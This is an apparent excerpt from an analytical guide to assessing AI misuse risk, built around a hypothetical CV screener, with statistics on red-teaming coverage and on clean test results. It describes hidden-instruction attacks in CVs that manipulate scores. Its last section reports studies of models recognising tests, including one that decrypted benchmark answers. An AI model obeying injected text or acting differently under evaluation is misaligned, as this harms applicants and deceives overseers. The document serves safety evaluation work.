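An automated attacker that is rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever worked last time. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) illustrates this with results from ASPIRE, another testing tool. When ASPIRE only exploited what had already worked, it had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. When it only explored, it had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. A checker who compared only success rates would prefer the first search, even though it found less than a third as many vulnerabilities.

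Several recent tools therefore build variety into the search. The tool in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has to cover six categories and avoid near-copies of earlier prompts. With the same number of queries allowed to GPT-OSS-20B, it found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 12 for human experts, 18 for fixed templates and 23 for an earlier automated tool. The comparison covers only one model, and most of the categories, such as deliberate underperformance, concern faults in the model rather than things people do with it. The result is good evidence for automated search, but it doesn't show that the tool would find about four times as many misuses of a hiring product as human experts would.

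Damianakis and Psounis built a tool that works through a published taxonomy of 34 techniques for hiding instructions in text that an agent reads. It tries every subtype, then reworks the attempts that failed. Against Qwen3.6-35B, it succeeded at least once with more than 90% of the techniques, while none of the tools they compared it with exceeded 65%. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the hardest target they tried, its success rate was 20% to 50% higher than that of recent competitors.

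The variety of attacks also affects the fixes, because developers train new models on the attacks that worked. In one experiment that Damianakis and Psounis report, training a model on attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, also settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. Google rewards its Gemini 4 testing system for finding new kinds of manipulation, but not for rewording old ones.

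An attacker that may use any technique can succeed less often than one limited to a single technique. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the unrestricted attacker succeeded in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts, while the restricted one succeeded in 64%. A provider that tested only with the unrestricted attacker would have underestimated how easily the single technique works.

But many techniques can serve the same misuse. If the CV company's automated attacker finds thirty ways to hide an instruction, they all belong to one misuse type, in which an applicant deceives the screener to get an interview. The company has learned a lot about that entry but nothing about those for the recruiter or the manager. ASPIRE counts each combination of consequence, method and setting as a separate vulnerability, which is more useful here. A checker who reads "90% coverage" in a file should ask what the company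 counted.

### The records a checker needs

Because the same exercise can yield so many different rates, a checker needs the material from which the company calculated them. For the CV screener, she should ask for these records:

| Record | What it should contain | What the checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Harms and users the team considered, those it left out and why, and the product version | Compare it with the hazard analysis and look for the recruiter and the manager |
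| Hours | Time per tester and per topic, and computing time for automated tests | See whether the dismissals got three days or twenty minutes |
| Tester skills | Each tester's relevant experience and ties to the company | Find out whether anyone had ever hired or dismissed staff |
| Attempts | Every input and output, including unsuccessful ones, with settings, safeguards and number of tries | Recalculate the rate for one try and for fifteen |
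| Scoring rule | The written rule, its date, any cutoff, the judge's instructions and version, and a sample that people checked | Rescore some of the outputs under a different rule |
| Failures | Each harmful result, how severe it was and how often it recurred | Repeat a few on the version that is on sale |
| Fixes | The change, its date and the retest, or the reason for leaving the problem alone | Try a new variant of an attack that the company says it has blocked |

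Public reports include only some of this information, and what they include varies. VentureBeat compared three system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave success rates for each type of product. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark results but did not show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models but did not give absolute rates. OpenAI has since begun to publish results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts, as in its GPT-6 Astra card.

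Summaries of severity need the same support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the company found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". To assess that statement, a checker would need to know where Anthropic draws the line for "critical", who searched and for how long, and which near misses fell just below it. (How much a search without a single failure can prove is a statistical question.)

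Coverage counts every misuse type the company examined, including those the product withstood, but records of failed attacks are easy to discard because they give the developer nothing to fix. If the CV company's testers spent two days trying to upload the CVs of current staff and the form rejected every one, the record of those attempts is the company's best evidence that it took the dismissals seriously. If the company records only the attacks that worked, it will look as though nobody tested for this misuse.

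## What does each method miss, and can the gap be estimated?

Hazard analysis works from a description of the CV screener, while red-teaming tests the screener itself. Hazard analysts can therefore foresee, before any code exists, that a recruiter might use the screener to choose whom to dismiss, but they will miss whatever the description leaves out or gets wrong.

Suppose the design documents state that the system scores each CV separately. To save money, an engineer later has the language model read ten CVs at a time. An applicant's hidden text can now lower the scores of the other nine applicants. Analysts who trust the documents will write in their grid that this is impossible. A tester who hides an instruction in one CV may see the other scores change and discover the misuse by accident.

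| Misuse | Hazard analysis | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant hides text to raise his own score | Finds it, but can't show whether it works | Finds it and measures how often it works |
| Applicant hides text to lower rivals' scores | Misses it if the documents are out of date | Finds it if testers look at the whole batch |
| Recruiter scores current staff to choose whom to dismiss | Finds it if choosing the CVs counts as a step | Finds it only if the scope or a tester's experience suggests it |
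| Manager takes a gap in a CV for illness | Finds it if the grid includes people who only read the output | Finds it only if testers with management experience write down what they conclude |
| Employee with a login looks up her former husband's application | Misses it if the grid has no row for her | Misses it if every tester plays a recruiter or an applicant |

Testers usually need a sign that something has gone wrong. Hidden text in a CV makes the score jump if it works. But the CVs of current staff get ordinary scores, so a tester who isn't already thinking about dismissals won't notice that the scores could be used to choose whom to dismiss. Analysis is therefore better at finding misuses in which people do harm with correct output, and red-teaming is better at finding misuses that depend on how the software behaves in practice.

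Both teams miss the employee with a login because they took their list of users from the same product brochure. Shared omissions like this are the main obstacle to estimating what the two methods missed.

### Breadth, depth and repeatability

The 64-cell grid covers every user and function the company listed, but each entry is shallow. A red team can spend a week on hidden text alone and learn which tricks work and how often, but it may spend no time on the manager.

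Analysis is usually cheaper than red-teaming, and much of it stays valid when the model inside the product changes, while red-team results can go out of date with each new model. An analysis grid is also easier to check because blank cells are visible. A red-team log records what the testers tried, so a checker needs her own list to notice what they never tried.

Neither method reliably gives the same result twice. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes two workshops held on the same day about a London service for patients on blood-thinning drugs. The workshops had different participants from the same professions, but used the same facilitators and the same diagram of the work. One group spent two hours on structured "what if" questions and listed 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a version of FMEA and listed 72.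 Fewer than half of the risks on each list had a match on the other.

Both the people and the methods differed, so the experiment can't show which was responsible. But Potts and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which two groups applied the same method to the same process and had few risks in common. Suokas reached a similar conclusion in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, a Finnish dissertation from 1985, after having analysts examine the same object independently. The dissertation attributed many omissions to the search procedures, which guide an analyst's judgment but don't determine the answer.

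Red-teaming is at least as variable when testers choose their own topics. *STAR* (2024) compared several collections of red-team conversations with language models. It found that in open-ended exercises by Anthropic and at the hacker conference DEF CON, testers' attempts clustered around malicious use and narrow failures such as leaks of personal data, although the organisers had not described these as key targets. If two such exercises produce different lists, the products may differ, or the testers may just have chosen different topics.

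Hardly anyone has tested hazard analysis and red-teaming against each other on the same AI product. The nearest comparison comes from software security. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the company Snyk gave AI reviewers the same code as its own rule-based scanner, which checks for known kinds of flaw, somewhat as an analyst works through a taxonomy. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, found everything the scanner had found in ten of 17 classes of vulnerability, and none of it in four. Snyk's conclusion that the two approaches catch different problems is plausible, but these scores can't show what the scanner missed, because its own findings were the answer key.

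### Using each method to direct the other

In a combined design, testers use a taxonomy to decide where to look, then add anything unexpected they find to it. STAR generates its instructions to testers from a fixed set of parameters. For the CV company, one instruction might be to play a manager, read ten summaries and look for harm to people with health problems. Gender stereotypes and racial bias were the most common topics in STAR's conversations, as intended, while the open-ended exercises had rarely covered them.

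A taxonomy can also be used to measure what automated testers have covered. Damianakis and Psounis report that the benchmarks usually used to evaluate defences for AI agents exercise only two to four of the six classes in their taxonomy of hidden instructions. A product can look robust on such a benchmark because the test left out the class it handles worst. They also cite results for three defences, of which PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate most but removed 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. A company that looked only at success rates would have chosen PI-Guard and been left with more distinct vulnerabilities than if it had chosen MELON.

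Incident reports can also reveal gaps in a hazard analysis. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, clinicians reported incidents through software that suggested entries from their existing hazard analysis as they typed. Over more than 15 months, the reports led analysts to 16 failures they had overlooked.

The CV company could have its testers follow instructions from the grid for two thirds of their time and test freely for the rest. Suppose a tester then happens to find the trick that lowers rivals' scores. The company adds it to the list and notes the new kind of risk it reveals, which is that one applicant's file can affect another applicant's result. It then considers whether the same risk applies to the other functions, and asks whether hidden text could put a false statement into another applicant's summary or remove a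 rival from the export. The next round of testing can start from these three entries.

Once the teams have read each other's work, their lists agree because they copied, so the agreement can't be used to estimate what is missing. The teams should therefore work separately and give dated lists to a third person before they start to cooperate.

### Estimating the gap from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching some more. If half the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, also works on lists.

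Suppose the hazard analysts list 40 misuse types and the red team lists 30, with 20 in common. The analysts found 20 of the red team's 30, or two thirds. If they found two thirds of all misuses, the total is 60:

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ entries in common = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 types, so about ten of the estimated 60 are missing, and estimated coverage is 50 ÷ 60, or 83%. Douglas Chapman's correction, commonly used for small numbers, gives an estimated total of (41 × 31) ÷ 21 − 1, or about 59.5, with a 95% interval from roughly 50 to 70. The teams may therefore have missed anywhere from almost no types to about 20.

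That interval allows only for chance. It assumes that the searches were independent, so the analysts were no more likely to find a misuse the red team had found than one it had missed. Suppose instead that both teams worked from the same taxonomy and their lists share 28 entries. The estimated total falls to (40 × 30) ÷ 28, or about 43, and the teams have found 42. The company can report 98% coverage, although the teams together have found eight fewer types than before. The lists overlap because the taxonomy prompted both teams to think of the same misuses, and both teams are likely to have missed whatever it omits.

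Teams that divide the work create the opposite error. If the analysts deliberately leave technical attacks to the red team and the lists share only five entries, the formula gives 240. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a real case in which researchers used two programs to find citations in a collection of computer-checked mathematics. One program searched for labels and the other for names. Because an author needs only a label or a name to cite something, the searches overlapped little, and the estimate implied that they had found only 27–35% of the citations. False matches by name further inflated the estimated gap.

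The estimate can be too low even if the teams never communicate, because some misuses are easier to think of than others. Suppose there are 30 easy misuse types and 30 hard ones, and each team finds 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. On average, each list has 33 entries and the two lists share 25.5. The estimate is then (33 × 33) ÷ 25.5, or about 43, so the company would conclude that it had missed two or three types when it had missed almost 20. Misuses that neither team could have thought of don't affect the estimate.

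### How the estimates have performed

Software engineers began using capture-recapture on inspections in the early 1990s, treating each inspector's findings as a separate catch. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on data from real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and some estimates were substantially too low.

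One recommended version, the jackknife, allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Its simplest form adds most of the number of entries that only one searcher found to the total found. If four searchers find 50 misuse types, and 16 of these appear on only one list, the estimate is 50 + (3 ÷ 4) × 16 = 62. The CV company could ask a recruiter, an employment lawyer, a security tester and a language model to search separately.

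*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that research mostly supports the same choice, but that more experience of using it in practice is needed. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also found that the standard assumptions lead to underestimates, and that a correction based on past experience improved the results. Briand and colleagues were less successful when they adjusted estimates by the errors from earlier inspections, and a provider assessing its first product has no earlier errors to use.

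*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes a case closer to misuse assessment. Two defence contractors were competing to supply the same vehicle-mounted equipment to the British Ministry of Defence, so each analysed the equipment's hazards under the same requirements and safety standard. They spent almost the same time on three related safety tasks (344 and 350 hours). Independent safety auditors compared their hazard lists halfway through and again at the end.

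| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1 | 45 hazards | 40 hazards |
| Contractor 2 | 33 hazards | 41 hazards |
| In common | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

Caseley and colleagues think the improvement may show that the work had matured. But if about 11 hazards were still missing at the halfway point, the combined list should have grown. Instead, it shrank by ten. Some entries may have disappeared because the designs changed, or because the second auditor matched hazards more generously than the first. Both contractors also used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects, so their lists could have converged without becoming more complete. The estimate of 46.9 is therefore weak evidence that only one hazard was missing.

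The comparison was still useful. Only one contractor had listed exposure to excessive vibration, and only the other had listed inadequate ventilation, though both hazards now look obvious. The ministry told the winner about some of its potential omissions. It could do this by reading both lists, without assuming they were independent.

AI researchers have tried the method on other gaps. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested it on logs of what AI agents had done. The experiment interrupted the software that forwarded the logs, so that entries went missing, while a separate record kept the true number of actions. With two activity logs that lost entries in the same interruptions, the 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro added a different kind of evidence, a record of what had changed by the end of the run, it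 did so in 269. (The study excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults. If all of them count as failures, the success rate falls from 97% to 90%.)

Two teams that use the same taxonomy can miss the same misuses, as the two activity logs can lose the same actions. Theodoro found that the results don't reveal this. In one simulation, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that the final record could not show than to lose other actions. The share of intervals containing the true value fell to about 19%, yet the intervals were hardly wider than before. A checker therefore has to examine how the teams worked to find out whether they shared a blind spot.

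The same concern applies when language models do the searching. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and xAI looked for defects that researchers had planted in a set of instructions for AI agents. Each company's model missed different defects, but together they found all of them. This is a reason to use models from several companies rather than run one model several times. But the researchers had to think of those defects to plant them, so the result is weaker evidence about misuses that nobody has thought of.

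### Estimating the gap from rare findings

Good-Turing estimation needs only one set of findings, if the team recorded repeats. Suppose the CV company's testers report 400 misuses, and 12 types of misuse appear exactly once. The chance that the next finding will be a new type is about 12 ÷ 400, or 3%.

To see why, suppose each finding is written on a card, and the cards are shuffled and dealt one at a time. The last card shows a new type only if that type occurs once in the pack. Twelve of the 400 cards show such a type, so the chance that the last card shows a new type is 12 in 400. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed the idea during their wartime work on codes.

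*Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) gives formulas for the method's error. If another eight types appear exactly twice, the typical error is about 1.3 percentage points. With the least favourable mix of types, it is about 3.9 points. A guaranteed limit on the error is much wider. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes one that holds for any mix of types. With 400 findings and 95% confidence, it places the estimate within about 26 points of the truth. The company would need about 29,000 findings to reduce that to three points.

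A 3% chance of something new also doesn't show how many types are missing. It could come from a single type that accounts for 3% of what testers would find, or from 300 types that each account for 0.01%. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough lower limit on the number of missing types by squaring the number of types seen once and dividing by twice the number of types seen twice. Here that is 12² ÷ (2 × 8) = 9.

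*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods to automated software testing. It treats each kind of program behaviour as a species, and each test input as an animal caught by an ecologist. Böhme ran a fuzzer, a program that tests software with generated inputs, on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, even though the theory assumes that each draw is independent of the last and the fuzzer builds on inputs that worked.

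In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) used a search program to find more accurate estimators, with roughly 80% of Good-Turing's mean squared error. But fuzzing has two advantages that a misuse assessment lacks. A fuzzer can produce millions of inputs, and software classifies the behaviour each one triggers. The CV company has 400 findings, and people have to decide whether two of them are the same.

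Other researchers have applied the idea to AI, but not to misuse. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) estimates how much of a machine-learning system's working environment its data barely covers. It counts conditions that appear too rarely as well as those that never appear, which would suit a company that wants every misuse type tested several times. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much a language model knows but has not yet expressed, such as the number of theorems. Theodoro cites VSAT, a 2026 project that uses capture-recapture to estimate how complete a security audit by language models is, treating each angle of the audit as a separate catch. VSAT comes closest to misuse, but it looks for security flaws in web applications, so it would not count a manager who misreads an accurate summary.

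### What counts as one misuse

Both kinds of estimate depend on how the company divides misuse into types. One of the defence contractors listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, while the other wrote "human error". That could count as one match, three matches or none. In the London clinic study, two researchers separately judged which risks matched, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.48 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They added a category for partial matches and discussed the rest until they agreed.

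These judgments can determine the result. Suppose five of the 20 matches between the CV company's two lists are doubtful. If a checker rejects them, the estimated total rises from 60 to 80. If she accepts all 20 and five more partial matches, it falls to 48. A sensible company would have the lists matched by two people who don't know which answer it prefers, and would publish the range of estimates.

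A provider could also manipulate a Good-Turing estimate without inventing any findings. If the CV company's automated attacker logs another 800 successful uses of hidden text, the company divides the 12 types seen once by 1,200 findings instead of 400, and the estimated chance of a new type falls from 3% to 1%. If the company instead groups those 12 types under "other", the estimate falls to zero. A checker needs the individual findings and a sorting rule that the company wrote before it counted them.

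Even if the 800 extra findings were reported honestly, they would be misleading. Good-Turing predicts what the same testers will find next if they carry on in the same way, so it predicts what customers will do only if the testers resemble them. An automated attacker may make thousands of attempts to raise a score, while real employers may seldom see hidden text but read summaries every day. The 3% would then describe the attacker's next success and be almost no help in predicting how managers will interpret a gap in a CV.

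Finally, the estimates count every misuse equally, so ten missing types might all be minor nuisances or might include the dismissals. The company could estimate severe misuses separately, but the numbers soon become too small for a stable estimate. If one team lists six severe types, the other lists five and they share three, the estimated total is ten, of which they know eight. If they shared four, the estimate would be 7.5.

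The teams may also disagree about which misuses are severe. The two defence contractors' final lists had 35 hazards in common, and the contractors gave the same severity to 23 of them. For two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other chose "catastrophic". Differences in design explained some of the disagreement, since one contractor used more toxic materials.

These problems make the estimates more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If two careful teams with the same brief have few entries in common, each has missed much of what the other found, whatever the true total. If they have many in common, the checker still has to find out whether that is because the teams think alike.

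### Checking the list against later incidents

The most direct measure is the share of later incidents that the list had anticipated. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, proposed measures of this kind for the chemical industry. He distinguished coverage, which compares a method's findings with those of other methods, from validity, which compares them with accidents. According to Caseley and colleagues, his experiments gave HAZOP a coverage of 89% and a validity of 71%. Comparing an analysis only with other analyses may therefore overstate how complete it is.

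*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared FMEA results with incident reports at two English hospitals. Teams of staff had used FMEA to list what could go wrong when doctors and nurses prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The hospitals' incident database contained 22 relevant reports from 2006 to early 2009, and the teams had listed the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). With so few reports, the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 77%.

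Seven of the nine missed incidents were doses that staff had failed to give, the most common type of incident in the database. The teams did their analysis in 2009, after most or all of these incidents had happened, which makes the omission more surprising and means the study tested their knowledge of the past as much as their foresight. Shebl and colleagues also found little relationship between how often the teams expected a failure and how often staff reported it, though reports are an imperfect guide to how often failures happen.

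*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports a similar result in radiotherapy, where a British centre's list of failure modes missed 13 of 38 incidents, or about a third.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a database. They judged whether four methods, including HAZOP and FMEA, would have identified each contributing cause. The overall figure was 55%, falling from 66% for physical causes to 49% for human ones and 33% for those in management and information. Nobody had carried out the analyses beforehand, so hindsight may have inflated these figures. The ranking of causes still matters for the CV screener, because dismissals and misread summaries are human and managerial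 problems.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable score for an AI provider's pre-release list. To produce one, a checker would need the dated list, a set of later incidents and people to match the incidents to the list. If the CV company had listed 17 of 25 later incidents, its score would be 68%.

A vague list would score even higher, because an entry such as "a user misuses the system" matches every incident and would give the company 100%. To detect this, the checker can mix invented incidents with the real ones. If the people doing the matching also find entries for most of the invented incidents, however far-fetched, the entries are too broad.

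Good safeguards distort the score in the other direction. Suppose the company lists hidden text and dismissals and blocks both completely, but fails to list managers taking a gap for illness. If the next year brings five incidents, all of this unlisted kind, the company scores 0%. Without the safeguards, the two listed misuses might have caused 45 more incidents, and the same list would have scored 45 out of 50, or 90%. The checker can correct for this by also counting blocked attempts, such as rejected uploads of staff CVs, if the company keeps logs of them.

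Misuses like the manager's seldom reach an incident database, so a list that omits them may still score 100% against it. Some months after release, the company could look for such cases by asking a sample of its customers' managers why they rejected particular applicants.

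## What does a test that finds no harm prove?

Testing can't rule out harm from a misuse that is missing from the list, and may not rule it out even for a listed misuse. Suppose the CV company hides an instruction in each of 520 CVs, uploads each one once, and no score rises. The filter for hidden text may work, or it may fail too rarely for 520 attempts to reveal a failure.

### The rule of three

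If the filter fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it passes n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A filter that fails 1% of the time would pass all 520 attempts in only about one test in 200, so the company can be fairly sure that its filter fails less often than that. But a filter that fails 0.1% of the time would pass 59% of such tests, so the company can't rule out that rate.

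By convention, the upper bound is the failure rate at which a test would have a 5% chance of finding no failures. If p is the failure rate and n is the number of attempts, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 520 attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound is 3 ÷ 520, or about 0.58%.

That still allows roughly 5,800 failures per million such requests. Here "such requests" means CVs with hidden instructions, not all CVs. If one applicant in a hundred hides an instruction, a million applications contain 10,000 attempts, and up to 58 could succeed. An employer might accept that. But if the same test result came from a general-purpose model and the requests were for help with a biological weapon, 5,800 useful answers per million would be far too many. (The bound is a worst case, and the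 true rate may be zero.)

Each misuse type also needs its own bound. If the company spread its 520 attempts evenly over the forty types in its file, each type got 13, and a clean result on 13 attempts is consistent with a failure rate of up to 21%. A checker should therefore ask how many attempts went to each type.

### How far a clean result should change a checker's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how strongly a result favours one failure rate over another. Suppose the filter fails either 0.1% of the time, which the company considers too often, or 0.05% of the time, which it would accept. A clean run of 520 has a probability of 59.4% in the first case and 77.1% in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

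[(1 − 0.001) ÷ (1 − 0.0005)]⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

A ratio of 1 would mean the test result gave no evidence either way. A checker who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the higher rate a probability of about 44%, so she has learned little from the test.

The same formula gives the number of attempts she would need. If pᵤ is the unacceptable rate, pₛ is the acceptable one and τ is the likelihood ratio she wants, then

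n ≥ ln τ ÷ ln[(1 − pᵤ) ÷ (1 − pₛ)]

The table gives Kaur's results when the acceptable failure rate is half the unacceptable one. For a failure rate ten times lower, the test has to be about ten times as long.

| Effect of a clean result on the odds that the system is unsafe | Unacceptable rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divides them by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
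| Divides them by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator needs the bottom row if it thinks releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and it starts from even odds that the system is safe.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift the odds within a fixed budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds when the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms rarer than that, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Nobody has measured the rates well enough to know whether help with weapons falls in this range.

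The figure of 100,000 is an assumption about cost, and automated testing may already have made it too low. But running ten times as many prompts lowers the limit only tenfold, and the extra prompts must be independent of the old ones. A broader definition of failure can help more. The CV company could count any rise in score, instead of only those that get an applicant onto the shortlist. Small rises are probably more common than large ones, so finding no rises at all is more informative, and it also rules out large rises in that test.

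A test run with no failures can be strong evidence when the failure rates being compared are relatively high. If a filter's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 520 tests without a failure favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1. One failure would still favour the lower rate by about 7 to 1, since a filter with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure in 520 tests favours the higher rate, but only by about 1.5 to 1. No number of tests without a failure can prove that a filter is unbeatable, although a failure that testers can reproduce does prove that it can be beaten.

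### Why a good tester needs fewer trials

Fixed prompts give little evidence per attempt because even an unsafe system passes nearly all of them. Suppose the company hires a tester who, given a week, defeats nine in ten unsafe systems. She also reports success against one in ten safe ones, perhaps because she sometimes mistakes a random change in score for an effect of her instruction. She would then have a 10% chance of failing against the CV screener if it was unsafe and a 90% chance if it was safe, so one failed week divides the odds that it is unsafe by nine. By Kaur's calculation, the screener would have to pass about 4,400 fixed prompts in a row to provide the same evidence, if an unsafe system failed 0.1% of them and a safe one failed 0.05%.

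Another reason to distrust an attack success rate on its own is that a tester may also report success against safe systems. If another tester defeats 90% of unsafe systems but also reports success against 85% of safe ones, her failure divides the odds that the system is unsafe by only 1.5. Five failed weeks by testers like her would divide them by 7.6, which is less than the first tester achieved in one week. Kaur's percentages are illustrative and do not describe any real team.

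The whole week of testing counts as one trial. If the tester tries a hundred instructions and adapts each to the last response, the attempts aren't independent, and a company that entered n = 100 in the formula would greatly exaggerate its evidence. A second trial needs a fresh start, preferably with a different tester who hasn't seen the first one's notes.

To measure how good its testers are, the CV company could give them a copy of the screener with a known weakness, without telling them which copy it is. If they miss the weakness half the time, their failure to break the real product is much weaker evidence that the product is sound. The company also needs to know how often they report a problem in a sound copy. This is harder to measure because the company must first be confident that the copy is sound. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build weakened reference models but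 almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur also examined whether eight widely used test suites are large enough to support developers' claims, such as the claim that a new model is safer than the old one. At an assumed failure rate of 1%, none of the suites had an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had halved. The chance was 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts), 18.7% for HarmBench (400) and 59.3% for SafetyBench, the largest with 2,100. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts for each model.

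It is easier to show that one model's failure rate is below some limit. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all of 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. For a model that fails 0.1% of the time, it takes 2,995 prompts to bring the chance below 5%, and none of the suites has that many. Such a model would pass AdvBench 59.4% of the time and StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73.1% of the time.

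The audit covers only the suites' size. Kaur assumed the failure rates, and some of the suites don't measure harmful answers at all. For instance, the 250 prompts from XSTest are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much. The audit therefore can't show which suite is best, but it shows that even finding no failures with the largest one is compatible with about 1,400 failures per million requests.

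### Related and unrealistic prompts

All these figures assume independent trials. Suppose the CV company wrote only 20 different instructions and pasted each into 26 CVs. If the filter catches an instruction in one CV, it will probably catch the same words in the next, so 520 uploads give less information than 520 different attacks would. The usual correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

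where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. Even with a weak correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.5. The 520 uploads are then worth about 149 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.58% to 2%. If all 26 copies always behaved alike, the company would really have only 20 trials and an upper bound of 14%. Kaur notes that this correction is an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups for formal reports.

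A similar problem arises when a test samples several responses to each prompt. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led Claude 2, a model from 2023, to give a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But it sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. That number would best predict how often users receive a harmful response.

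A test also gives a bound only for the kind of input it contains. If all 520 CVs used white text, the result gives no bound for instructions in one-point type. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. On a measure of similarity in wording, the test prompts averaged 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real questions. The suites therefore don't represent ordinary use, but their designers meant them to resemble attacks. They might resemble real attacks quite well, but nobody can check because no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

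The CV company is better placed than the makers of those suites because it can ask customers for permission to search old applications for hidden text, then build its test from the tricks applicants really use.

### Models that recognise a test

A clean result is also misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three companies' product lines, the newest model scored highest. Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to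 *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

These models had to be asked whether they were being tested, and might not consider it otherwise, but some models do so on their own. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised that it was being tested on web research and decrypted the answers.

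Whether a model recognises a test matters only if that changes what it does, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 open models received the same harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. That fell to 13.2% when the introduction said that a grader would assess the response, as one would expect if models behave better under test. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the introduction said that the situation was real, so the models may just have become more careful when told that something was at stake. Most of the models were also small, and only 21 of the 140 differences for individual models were statistically significant.

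Another approach is to alter the model's internal activity. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified the 5,000 neurons in the model QwQ-32B whose activity changed most when it wrote that it was being tested. When they held these neurons at their usual level, such remarks almost disappeared and the model refused fewer harmful requests. Refusals also fell in answers without any such remark, and the remarks accounted for only 4–10% of the drop. About half of the drop came from the neurons' direct effect on refusal. The result therefore does not establish that the model had refused because it noticed the test. Earlier experiments that suppressed test recognition may also have weakened refusal by accident.

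Other researchers also disagree about these remarks. According to ram bharadwaj, the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that the remarks inflate measured safety and that newer open models make them more often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found the remarks have little effect on behaviour.

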